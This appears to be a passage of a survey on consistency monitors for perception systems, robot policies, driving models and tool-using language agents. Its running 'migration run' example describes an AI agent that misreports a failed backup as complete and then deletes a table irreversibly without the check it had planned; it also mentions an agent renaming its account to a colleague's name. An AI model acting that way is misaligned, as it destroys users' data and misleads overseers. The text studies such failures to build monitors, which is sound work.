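The rules so far give a yes or a no, based on a cutoff that someone has to choose. Engineers have had a graded version since the 1960s in the Kalman filter, which estimates something that changes over time, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. At each step, the filter predicts the next measurement and calculates how far the actual one is likely to be from that prediction. The difference between the actual and predicted measurements is called the innovation.

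A large innovation means that the measurement or the prediction is probably wrong. To decide what counts as large, engineers calculate the normalized innovation squared (NIS), which *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) defines, in slightly different notation, as

ε = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

Here ν is the innovation and S is its covariance, which describes the expected size of the deviations under the filter's model and how they vary together. When the innovation is a single number, ε is the squared ratio of the innovation to its standard deviation. If the filter's assumptions hold, ε follows a chi-square distribution, which gives how often each value should occur by chance.

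Suppose the filter predicts that the car ahead is 100 meters away, with a standard deviation of 2 meters, and the radar measures 105 meters. Then ε = (5/2)² = 6.25. For a correct filter, 95% of ε values lie below 3.84 and 99.7% lie below about 8.8. The measurement would fail a test with a 95% threshold but pass one with a 99.7% threshold. A reading of 110 meters would give ε = 25 and fail both.

This is the only check in this section whose false-alarm rate can be set in advance, by choosing the threshold. At a 99.7% threshold, a correct filter that receives ten measurements a second still raises about 108 false alarms an hour.

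*Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) uses the 99.7% threshold to detect faulty measurements. It notes that the test needs no ground truth but relies on consistent estimates, meaning that the filter's stated uncertainty has to match its real errors. If S is too small, the filter rejects good measurements and continues with its wrong prediction. Similarly, the agent in the migration run carried on as if the backup had succeeded, despite the error message.

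Engineers can also check the filter itself by averaging NIS over many measurements and dividing by the number of quantities in each one. The result should be close to 1. A higher value means the filter is overconfident or biased, and a lower value means it overestimates its errors. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), a paper on tuning these filters, sets both an upper and a lower limit from a chosen false-alarm rate, so it also counts suspiciously good agreement as a fault, which a monitor that only counts contradictions would not flag.

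*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that this average can't be interpreted in the usual way once a filter keeps only the measurements that pass the test. For a single quantity and a 95% threshold, the average over the accepted measurements falls from 1 to about 0.76, even if the filter is perfectly tuned. An engineer who looked only at those measurements would wrongly conclude that the filter overestimates its uncertainty.

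### Finding the faulty sensor

A large innovation doesn't show whether the measurement or the prediction is at fault. The 2022 driving study by Antonante and colleagues, used in the previous section to illustrate diagnostic graphs, is the most detailed test of whether a monitor can identify which part has failed.

The researchers ran Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately by camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), then merges the results, which gives four outputs. Each output could have three types of fault: a missing or imaginary obstacle, a position more than 2.5 meters off, or a wrong class. The 18 tests compared every pair of outputs for each type of fault. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys walking into the road.

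Most of these tests compare sensors at the same instant. For comparisons across time, the researchers had to allow for motion. If a sensor reported an obstacle's velocity, they used it to project the obstacle's position forward before comparing it with the next detection. Otherwise, they used the average speed for the obstacle's class and a looser limit on position.

The most accurate method for identifying faults was a factor graph, which calculates the most probable set of faults given all the test results. It learned how reliable each test was from the simulator's record of where everything really was, so it needs labels for training but not when running. With tests from a single instant, it had 85.22% precision and 67.12% recall. Its overall accuracy was much higher than its recall, at 93.30%, because most faults are absent most of the time and every correct "no fault" counts toward accuracy.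 Adding comparisons across time raised the best precision for faults in the outputs from about 90% to 97%.

A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm whenever any test failed, did better than the factor graph at merely detecting that something was wrong. It was right 89.09% of the time, compared with 76.67% for the factor graph, which sometimes attributed a failed test to a false alarm. Adding comparisons across time raised the factor graph's accuracy to 81.60% but lowered the simple rule's to 85.28%. The drop may have occurred because extra tests give the rule more chances to raise a false alarm, although each figure comes from fewer than 170 samples.

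In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But as the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

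As a remedy, Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could predict that a deer which has just left the radar's view probably still exists. In ten further runs of the scenario, under different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average of 7.54 seconds' warning.

### What causes false alarms

A flicker check can raise a false alarm when an object is briefly hidden. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and comes out half a second later, a check with T set to one second raises an alarm even if the detector made no mistake. A shorter T would avoid this but would also miss detector errors that last just as long. The edge condition in PerceMon doesn't help, because the van may be in the middle of the picture.

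Faulty tracking of motion can make correct output look inconsistent. *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (Zhang, Borse and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The usual check estimates how each pixel moves between two frames (the optical flow), shifts the first frame's labels accordingly and compares them with the second frame's. Human-made segmentations should score close to 1 on this check, but they averaged 0.87 on one set of driving video and 0.95 on a set of videos that each followed a single object. Since the labels were correct, the shortfall came from the check.

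Their alternative matches each pixel to the most similar-looking pixel in the other frame, whether or not it shows the same physical point. A match therefore exists even if something has covered the original point. With this matching, the correct segmentations scored 0.98 and above 0.99. The check is also less strict, since a wrong label can pass if a similar-looking pixel nearby has the same wrong label. Even so, the new score followed the true consistency more closely than the flow-based score on most of the models and datasets tested.

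The detector's output was correct in 12% of "appear" alarms, and identity errors caused those alarms. PerceMon also depends on identity. If the tracking software gives a car a new number, no object in the previous frame has that number, so the rule raises an alarm even though the detector found the car in both frames.

These checks get harder when frames are far apart. Kang and colleagues dropped the flicker check for nuScenes, a driving dataset with two labeled frames per second, because the frames were too infrequent. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 7 meters in half a second. Its bounding boxes in consecutive frames may not overlap, so software can easily mistake it for a different car. A pedestrian also has time to step out of sight and back between frames.

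### Recent tests

Checking for detections that flicker between frames cannot reveal a cyclist that the detector misses in every frame. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors the detector's internal activations for signs of such misses. It summarizes a lidar-based detector's activations in each frame with statistics such as the mean and maximum. A small neural network uses these summaries over four frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car.

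TRIM needs many labels for training. The researchers used 22,507 frames in which people had marked the true objects, including 3,040 frames with a miss. Like the factor graph, it works without labels only after training. It also does not explicitly compare one frame's output with the next, so it is only loosely related to a contradiction check.

Using several frames helped only slightly. AUROC rose from 0.686 with a single frame to 0.704 with four, and windows of two to eight frames gave nearly the same results. At a threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, TRIM also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one, compared with 81.8% for the single-frame version. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so only about 18% of the alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as one signal among several rather than as a standalone alarm. They didn't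 compare it with a flicker check, which would have been difficult because they also used nuScenes.

Instead of using rules, one can ask a general model whether a sequence makes sense. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tested this with vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The researchers took sequences of four to eight frames, showing scenes such as colliding blocks, traffic and competitive dives, and swapped two neighboring frames in half of the sequences. The models had to say whether a swap had occurred. As a control, the researchers replaced a frame with random noise and asked whether any frame was corrupted.

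Five small open-weight models did well on the control, with the best reaching 99.6% on one dataset. On swapped frames, their highest accuracy on any dataset was 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored between 75.0% and 91.7% on a sample of the same task. When asked which frames had been swapped, one model mostly gave the second position, regardless of where the swap was.

A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, detected swaps better but still scored well below its own results on the control. Asking the models to reason before answering helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas didn't test any proprietary models, so their results don't show whether the strongest current systems have the same weakness. A model can be good at spotting bad frames but poor at noticing bad sequences, so anyone using a model to judge consistency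 should test that ability separately.

### What text agents lack

These checks rely on conditions that most agent logs lack. Physics limits how fast the world in a video can change, so a developer can choose a sensible T. A software agent can delete a table with one command, so a table's sudden disappearance isn't necessarily an error. In the migration run, the free disk space changed because the agent had copied the records. Some facts about software do persist, such as the fact that an email was sent, but they depend on the tool, and somebody has to write them down for each one.

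Position makes it fairly easy to recognize the same car in two frames. Matching references to the same object is harder in an agent's trajectory, because the agent may call one table "the old table", "the customer records" and a file path, and the table may also be renamed. The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" created the opposite problem, because a colleague's account had the same name. A monitor that matched people by name would have treated the two as one person.

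A camera also records every frame, whether or not anything has happened, so a car's absence from the output is evidence. An agent looks at something only when it chooses to, so a monitor can't infer whether the backup exists from a log that doesn't mention it for 20 steps. Even when the agent observes the same thing twice, the observations may be 50 steps apart, with many commands in between.

An agent's log lists the commands it ran, whereas a camera can't record why a pedestrian disappeared. A monitor can therefore use the log to check whether any command between two conflicting claims would explain the difference. It can't rule out every explanation this way, because other people and programs may change the same files without leaving a trace in the log.

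## Checking plans and reasoning against later actions

A trajectory also contains plans and reasoning, which a monitor can compare with the agent's later actions. This is easiest with robots, because a robot's plan is a list of numbers and a monitor can measure exactly how much the plan changes.

### Overlapping robot plans

Many robots run on a policy, a neural network that learns from human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. The policy predicts a block of actions, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy then predicts a new block from fresh images. Suppose each block contains 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before the next prediction. The last eight actions of the old block and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so a monitor can compare them without knowing the correct movements.

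Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a detector on this overlap called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). It has to allow for chance, because many policies choose at random among several good options. A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side might pick left in one prediction and right in the next. STAC therefore draws many possible action sequences at each prediction and compares the two distributions. It adds up the distances over the run:

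η_t = D(π̄_0, π̃_k) + D(π̄_k, π̃_2k) + … + D(π̄_{t−k}, π̃_t)

Here k is the number of actions the robot carries out between predictions. Where two blocks overlap in time, π̄ is the distribution from the older prediction and π̃ is the distribution from the newer one. D is a statistical distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that is zero when the two distributions match.

STAC adds up the distances, so it can detect a robot that is only slightly more erratic than usual but stays that way. If the typical distance is 0.1 and a task involves 15 comparisons, a normal run ends with a score of about 1.5. If the distance is 0.3 each time, the score passes 2 at the seventh comparison.

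To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded successful runs and took the 95th percentile of their final scores. The score never falls, so a run that ends below the threshold can't have crossed it earlier. The intended 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies to a whole run, whereas the rate in the Kalman test applies to each measurement. The 5% rate holds only for successful runs under the same conditions as the recorded ones, and only if enough runs were recorded. With ten recorded runs, a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of getting the highest score, so even a threshold at the recorded maximum gives false alarms in about 9% of successful runs.

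STAC doesn't need any failed runs but, like Naagarajan and Streif's detector, it does need labels showing that the recorded runs succeeded.

In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box, sometimes with dimensions that the policy hadn't seen in training. STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 6% of the successes. The policy succeeded 41% of the time with the unfamiliar boxes. Three monitors that scored the robots' observations by how unfamiliar they were raised an alarm on all of those successes, while STAC did so on 7%.

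Comparing whole distributions was important, as a simpler version based on the minimum distance between sampled actions raised false alarms on 73% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes. But STAC's overall accuracy was 96%, only slightly above the 94% of the best alternative that didn't compare plans over time, which used the policy's own training loss. STAC's lead was clearer on a task with several good ways to push an object. There, it was the only method with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) above 90%.

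### Robots that fail smoothly

A robot can also fail without changing its plan, which is its equivalent of a self-consistent error. It might steadily move an object to the wrong place, or stop. Its successive predictions then agree, so STAC has no inconsistency to detect. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of them.

Agia and colleagues therefore combined STAC with a second detector, a vision-language model, in a system called Sentinel. The model receives a description of the task, a video of the run so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies whether the robot is failing. Because it compares the robot's behavior with its goal, it can reveal that a consistent plan is wrong. On the same tests, the two detectors together caught 93% of failures, with a 7% increase in the false-positive rate.

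The second detector was too slow to replace STAC. It used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay may be acceptable when a robot has stalled, but not when it is about to knock something over. The detector also needed the video. Given only a single image in the box-closing test, it classified every run as a failure.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC and the vision-language model on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot that had to push a chair into place. STAC detected eight of the failures, the vision-language model detected nine, and together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. With so few runs, the true rates could be quite different.

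*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis, presents the same results and lists unsolved problems. The two kinds of failure may not cover every case, and an alarm from either detector stops the robot, so their false alarms can add up. The method also doesn't guarantee how many failures it will catch, and such a guarantee would require failed runs for calibration.

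### Faster checks for larger models

Drawing many action sequences at every prediction takes a lot of computation for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only two plans, the one the robot was following and the one that replaces it. It measures the average gap between the planned positions of the robot's hand and divides it by how far the hand is due to move. A gap of two centimeters therefore counts for more during slow, precise work than during a wide swing.

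Successful robots also change their plans, so the researchers smooth the result over time:

score now = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × latest gap

One sudden change with a gap of 1 raises the score by 0.1, and the effect then fades. If the gap stays at 1 for ten predictions, the score reaches 0.65. Seligmann and colleagues found that good detection required strong smoothing.

The comparison between this single-plan check and STAC used six real tasks and two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5. Both methods were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. The single-plan check scored higher in 9 of the 12 combinations of task and model, sometimes by a wide margin. On a drawer task with X-VLA, for example, the check scored 0.83 and STAC scored 0.18. In simulation, STAC scored slightly higher than the check with X-VLA (1.00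 against 0.96) and much lower with π0.5 (0.45 against 0.75).

Seligmann and colleagues suggest that STAC can flag a decision as an inconsistency. Before the robot reaches an obstacle, its policy may give equal probability to passing it on the left or right. Once the policy commits to the left, the distribution changes sharply, although the robot never changed course. A check that uses only the plan the robot followed does not count the abandoned alternative.

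The full system adds a detector that measures how far the VLA's internal activations are from those in its training data. This detector tends to work better when the robot keeps retrying the same action. The system adds only about 1% to 2% to the time each prediction takes, but it still misses failures that look normal to both detectors, such as when a robot moves steadily but doesn't follow its instruction.

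*Rewind-IL* (2026) uses the same overlap without training a separate detector, and *ActProbe* (2026) combines it with the size of the planned actions. For policies that predict one action at a time, and so have no overlapping plans, *ActProbe* measures the change from each action to the next. This can reveal jerky movement but not a broken plan.

### Driving models that state their reasoning

Some driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path. A monitor can check whether the path matches the explanation. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this in *Drive the Thoughts* with Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that plans 6.4 seconds of driving at a time. They collected 150 explanations and planned paths in a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

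The comparison is informative only if the explanation makes sense, because a car that faithfully follows a bad explanation is consistent but may still crash. Annotators therefore first checked whether each explanation matched the scene, proposed a safe maneuver and gave a coherent reason for it. Of the 150 explanations, 100 passed. Most of the others described something that the camera images didn't support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Explanations were reliable for 40 of the 52 cases of following another car, but for only 16 of the 42 lane changes.

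For the 100 reliable explanations, the annotators then judged whether the planned path carried out the stated maneuver and, separately, whether it was safe.

| Planned path | Inconsistent with the reasoning | Consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Safe | 19 | 72 | 91 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Seven of the nine unsafe paths (78%) were inconsistent with the reasoning, but so were 19 of the 91 safe ones (21%). Because most paths were safe, only 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths (27%) were unsafe. That is still three times the overall rate of 9%, and only 3% of consistent paths were unsafe. An inconsistency is therefore a reason to look more closely, but most are harmless. For example, a car may be safe staying in its lane even if the reasoning called for a lane change.

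These figures come from people's judgments, so even a monitor that detected every inconsistency would have a precision of only 27% for unsafe paths. They also rest on just nine unsafe cases, and a single annotator labeled most of the pairs. Results were similar for a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, of which ten were inconsistent and five were consistent.

The main test left out eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 because their explanations were unreliable. People did this screening, and a monitor in a car would need an automatic way to do it.

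### Why the monitor needs to know where the lane is

Yu and colleagues then tried to detect the inconsistencies automatically. A simple program that matched phrases to types of movement found only 9 of the 26 and raised 13 false alarms. Language models used as judges found more, but they also raised many false alarms when they saw only the path's coordinates.

The coordinates measure sideways movement from a straight line in the direction the car is facing at the start, so on a bend, a car that stays in its lane moves far from that line. In one case, the explanation was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the car did move 1.5 meters left relative to the center of the lane, from 0.96 meters right of it to 0.54 meters left. But because the road curved to the right, the path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the straight line, which looks like a contradiction of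 the explanation.

The researchers therefore used a map to find the lane that best fitted the path and gave each judge the car's distance from the center of that lane. This helped all four judges.

| Judge | Inconsistencies found, of 26: coordinates only | With lane position | False alarms, of 74: coordinates only | With lane position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 21 | 15 | 4 |
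| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 21 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 23 | 28 | 16 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 23 | 28 | 22 |

The small Qwen model with lane positions did better overall than the much stronger Claude model without them. Adding lane positions is similar to allowing for moving obstacles in the previous section's driving monitors. In both cases, the monitor has to discount expected changes before it looks for unexpected ones.

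Some errors remained because the judge lacked other information. For example, it had data only on the car's own movements, so it couldn't check whether the car was keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. Judges could also be too literal. One rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving forward at a few centimeters per second.

When given lane positions, every judge flagged the seven unsafe paths that people had called inconsistent. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also flagged 18 safe paths, so only 28% of the paths it flagged were unsafe. Two monitors that did not use the explanations, one based on unusual camera images and the other on the distance to other road users, flagged at most four of the nine unsafe paths.

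Waiting for an inconsistency to persist removed many false alarms, as smoothing did for the robots. The driving model replans every tenth of a second. When Yu and colleagues required Qwen to flag two plans in a row, its precision at finding inconsistencies rose from 58% to 88%, while its recall fell from 88% to 60%. Qwen took about 30 seconds per plan, which would be too slow in a real car. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about a tenth of a second.

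### Reasoning, commands and results in language agents

The log of an agent that uses software tools often contains a reason, an action and a result for each step. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for steps where these three don't fit together. The agent may call a tool that doesn't suit its stated intention, pass it the wrong inputs, ignore an error message, or carry on after an empty result. In the migration run, the note "backup complete" would fail this test because it follows an error from the backup tool.

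The test can miss the original mistake, because later steps may follow sensibly from a false assumption. FALAT therefore also uses the task, the tools, the agents' roles and the failed final answer to work out what a good run should look like, without reading the steps in between. It treats a step as suspect if the step conflicts with that expectation, if its reasoning, action and result don't match, or if it belongs to a part of the run that contributed to the outcome. A language model then traces how the suspect steps depend on one another and judges whether correcting one of them would have made the run succeed.

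Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. FALAT's best versions found the exact step that people had marked as decisive in 46.0% of the runs by automatically generated teams and 29.1% of those by hand-built teams. The best scores for an earlier method, CHIEF, were 37.3% and 17.0%. The researchers didn't test the match between reasoning, action and result on its own, so its contribution is unknown. Removing the expectation of a good run lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 36.5% on the automatically generated teams but made almost no difference on the hand-built ones.

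*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into explicit rules. A language model writes some of them at the start, from the tool descriptions and any company policy, and others at each step, from the task and the run so far. Every rule has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold.

In one customer-service run, the agent looked up a product and reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that counted the options in the tool's response and compared the total with the agent's figure, and the two didn't match. A program can check a rule like this, but a language model has to check vaguer ones. AgentRx records each violation with its evidence, and a judge uses that record to choose the step after which the run could no longer recover.

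The table shows how often the judge chose the same step as the human annotators, with and without the record of violations.

| Type of run | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Sample from earlier benchmarks | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The rules helped a lot on two types of run and very little on the others. The cloud-service runs usually had only three steps, which left little room for improvement. In the longer web and file runs, a real violation was not always the cause of the failure. One agent hallucinated that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plans on that file. The record pointed the judge to a safety block at step 51, long after the actual mistake.

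FALAT and AgentRx both start from a run already known to have failed, and in FALAT the language model is told that the final answer is wrong. Knowing that a run failed is a label, so the accuracy figures show how well these systems locate an error, not how well they detect one. Because all the test runs had failed, the results don't show how often the systems would blame a step in a successful run.

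AgentRx's rules could still be useful in a label-free monitor, since the step-by-step version needs only the run so far. The monitor's developers would first have to measure false alarms on successful runs. There may be many, because successful runs probably contain violations too. Annotators marked 295 separate failures in the 44 web and file runs, and the agent recovered from some of them.

In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) tested a narrower check that doesn't assume failure. A language model compares an agent's narration with its commands and their outputs. The check found no contradiction when the narration described events accurately and misstated only the agent's intent.

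### Was the deletion a justified change of plan?

At step 58 of the migration run, the agent deletes the old table without running the row-count comparison it planned at step 31. An AgentRx-style rule could catch this. Its guard would be a command that deletes the old table, and its assertion would be that the log already contains a comparison with matching row counts. If the rule required only a comparison, an agent could find 5,000 rows missing, delete the old table anyway and still pass.

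The rule would be too strict if the agent had found a better check. Suppose that at step 50 the agent compares checksums, short codes calculated from the contents of each table, and they match. Comparing row counts would then add almost nothing, because a checksum also reflects what is in the rows. The agent has still checked that the new table is complete, which was the purpose of the comparison it skipped. The rule would also be too strict if the user had told the agent at step 40 that the old records were test data and that it could delete them unchecked.

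Sometimes new information makes the planned check useless without making the deletion safe. The agent might learn that the migration merges duplicate customers, so the new table should have fewer rows than the old one. It can then reasonably drop the row-count comparison, but it still needs another way to look for missing records.

A monitor can't rely on the agent's stated reason, because the reason may be false. For example, the agent might write at step 57 that it can skip the comparison because a backup exists. This reasoning would match its action, so a monitor that compared only the two would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the monitor would have to trace the claim about the backup to the note at step 7, and then to the error message at step 6. A record of what the agent believes, and why, would make that easier.

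Nothing in the described run justifies the change. The only relevant event between the plan and the deletion is the report of lower disk space at step 45. Low disk space could explain why the agent wanted to delete the old table soon, but not why it skipped a comparison that needs almost no space. An explanation that first appeared after step 58 would be weak evidence, since the agent could have made it up afterwards.

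The monitors for robots and cars reduced false alarms by waiting to see whether an inconsistency lasted. Waiting doesn't work here, because the deletion happens once and the agent has no backup. The monitor has to read the deletion command before it runs and hold it until the agent compares the tables or gives a reason that the log supports. A false alarm adds only one extra query and a short delay.

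## Extracting and tracking an agent's beliefs

A camera monitor works with boxes, classes and positions, which a program can compare directly. A text agent's log is mostly sentences, so a monitor has to work out what each one claims before it can compare them. "Backup complete", "the dump finished fine" and "we can roll back if needed" all imply that a usable backup exists, though they share almost no words.

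### From free text to claims

Most extraction methods have a language model split the text into atomic claims that each state a single fact. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) also requires each claim to make sense on its own, so the model replaces pronouns with what they refer to. For example, "It finished" becomes "the backup of the customer table finished".

Splitting a sentence too finely can change its meaning. If the agent writes "once the row counts match, the old table can go" and the extractor keeps only the second half, the agent appears to believe that the table can already be deleted. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which looks for hallucinations in research agents, therefore keeps conditions attached to the claims they qualify. It also separates claims from planned actions, since "I'll back up the table" doesn't assert that a backup exists.

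The extractor can also hide a contradiction by rewording a claim. A model that has just read the error message at step 6 of the migration run might turn "backup complete" into "the agent attempted a backup", which is true. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has its extractor copy claims exactly as written, even if they look wrong or contradictory. An extractor can't copy a claim exactly and also replace its pronouns, so a monitor should probably store the original sentence next to the rewritten claim.

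Limits on the number of claims also cause errors. The same method takes at most ten claims from an answer. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) takes between 5 and 15 from a chatbot's response, then looks for contradictions among them in a separate step. Those limits may suit a single response, but ten claims would omit nearly everything in a 200-step log. A minimum of five could lead the model to invent claims when a message contains only two.

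*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from attempts at puzzles in three passes. Rules produce a draft list, a model adds missing claims, and a model removes invalid ones. When a claim recurs in different sentences, the method keeps each occurrence. A monitor needs these repeats to measure how long a belief lasted, but it shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

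Some extractors, such as the one in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), accept only claims they can trace to feedback from the environment. This rule makes sense for an agent that is building up knowledge for later tasks, but a monitor that followed it would discard the note at step 7, which is the claim it needs to catch. The monitor should keep such claims and mark them as unsupported.

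### Four ways to find out what an agent believes

Extraction finds only the beliefs that the agent writes down, and the agent in the migration run may never mention the time zone. A monitor can also ask the agent questions, require it to keep a written record, or read a summary that the agent stores as numbers.

| Method | What it can miss | What it can distort | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
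| Extract claims from the log | Beliefs the agent never states | Splitting and rewriting can change a claim | None |
| Ask at intervals | Beliefs nobody asks about, and changes between questions | The question can suggest an answer or make the agent think again | Changes the run if the answer stays in the agent's context |
| Require a written record | Whatever the agent leaves out | Old errors carry over, and the agent may not act on what it wrote | Large, especially if the record replaces the history |
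| Read a learned internal summary | Facts the reading tool can't decode | The tool may find information that the agent doesn't use | None from the reading itself, but developers must build the agent around the summary |

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking an agent to state its beliefs can change how it behaves. In one experiment, models wrote down their beliefs before every action, with the full history still available. On several tasks, they then reasoned less before choosing an action. When the researchers trained a small model on a number puzzle, writing down beliefs helped at first, but the advantage disappeared with further training.

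The answers also don't always show what determines the next action. DeepSeek R1 tended to work everything out again from the history instead of using the beliefs it had just written. A monitor that read only the stated beliefs could miss an error in that second calculation, or flag a belief that had no effect on the action.

A monitor can copy the agent at some step, question the copy and then discard it, which leaves the original run undisturbed. But the copy's answer may not reflect what the original agent believes. If asked whether a backup exists, the copy might reread the log, find the error message and say no, while the original carries on as if the backup existed. A vaguer question, such as "What is the state of the migration?", is less leading, but the answer may not mention the backup.

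### Written beliefs as a bottleneck

Lidayan and colleagues' main system, ABBEL, removes the interaction history from the model's input. At each step the model receives its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief. A second call then chooses the next action from the task instructions and the new belief alone. The belief text is therefore the only information about the run available when the agent chooses an action, which makes it much more useful to a monitor. However, the agent loses any information it leaves out of the belief.

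The researchers compared this with full access to the history on five tasks, including the word game Wordle and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. Success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop often came from omissions or mistakes in the beliefs, which carried over to later steps. The models could correct themselves when an observation contradicted a belief, but sometimes too few turns remained.

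One of these mistakes would be hard to detect as a contradiction. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code was 4518, and R1's belief still included it. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the other was not in the code. Of the codes on its list, only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit that result. R1 then ruled out 4518 by citing feedback on a guess it had never made.

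The two codes that R1 kept were both on its earlier list and both fit the new feedback, so comparing the new belief with the old one, or with the latest observation, would reveal no conflict. A monitor would have to check what evidence ruled out the digits 1 and 8, or recalculate the possible codes from the whole history.

Lidayan and colleagues recalculated beliefs this way for a similar puzzle, a three-character lock. A program used the history to work out which characters were still possible in each position, and training rewarded the model when its belief matched the program's result exactly. The model then made 9.0 wrong guesses on average, compared with 10.8 without this reward and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history. The check works without an answer key but requires exact rules, which most real tasks lack.

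For a programming task without such rules, Lidayan and colleagues scored each belief by how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from it. Training on that score raised the share of tests passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, still below the 51.9% achieved with the full history. In the migration run, the note "backup complete" should score badly because the error message would be hard to reconstruct from it. The researchers used the scores only for training and didn't test them as a way to detect errors.

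### How a false belief persists

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two false claims through a run in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The agent rewrote its memory at every step, using the previous memory, its last action and the new observation. At one step, the old memory placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The new memory corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot.

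That claim remained through several more updates, although the observations kept showing an empty pot. It then became too vague to judge and finally disappeared from the memory, which never included the fact that the pot was empty. The location error was corrected but came back while the agent was still in the kitchen.

Comparing successive memories would expose the location error, because the agent's stated location changed even though the agent had not moved. It would miss the error about the pot, which the memories repeated consistently. Comparing the memories with the observations would catch both errors.

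A monitor also needs to keep old versions of the memory. If it reads only the latest one, the false claim about the pot will look resolved once it disappears, even though the agent may already have acted on it. The monitor should treat a dropped claim as unresolved until an observation confirms or refutes it.

Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. They also compared several ways of training the memory. The best one, which had the model predict a signal of task progress, raised the average score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 45.23 to 49.01. They did not measure whether the memories contained fewer false claims.

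### Checking an update before storing it

Progression of States (PoS), a system by Luo and colleagues, tries to stop false claims from entering the record in the first place. The record has four parts:

B_t = (W_t, G, Δ_t^E, Δ_t^A)

W_t describes the world as the agent understands it at step t, and G is the goal. Δ_t^E contains facts the agent still needs to find out, and Δ_t^A contains things it still needs to get done. Luo and colleagues call these epistemic gaps and achievement gaps.

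The description of the world consists of entities, states and relations. In the migration run, the old table and the backup would be entities, "failed" would be a state of the backup, and "is a copy of" would be a relation between the two. Every state and relation has a source, a confidence level and any supporting evidence.

Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses one gap to work on and takes an action.
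2. It reads the result and drafts an updated record, called the candidate.
3. A checker called the Belief Sentinel, which has no connection to the robot monitor Sentinel, examines whatever the draft adds or changes. It looks for items that conflict with each other and for items that conflict with the latest observation or earlier evidence.
4. The checker sends possible problems back to the agent, which weighs them against the evidence and revises the draft.
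5. PoS stores the revised record, and the agent uses it to choose the next action.

In the migration run, the draft at step 7 would list the backup as complete immediately after an error message, and the checker should flag the contradiction. But the agent makes the final decision and could keep the claim. The checker also runs on the same language model as the agent, so both may miss the same errors.

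PoS's routine check covers only new or changed items and receives at most four recent steps. If it missed the false claim at step 7, the error message would soon fall outside those four steps. PoS would then depend on a wider audit to catch the claim, which it runs every 8 steps on most tasks and every 32 on one benchmark.

### What the check adds, and what it costs

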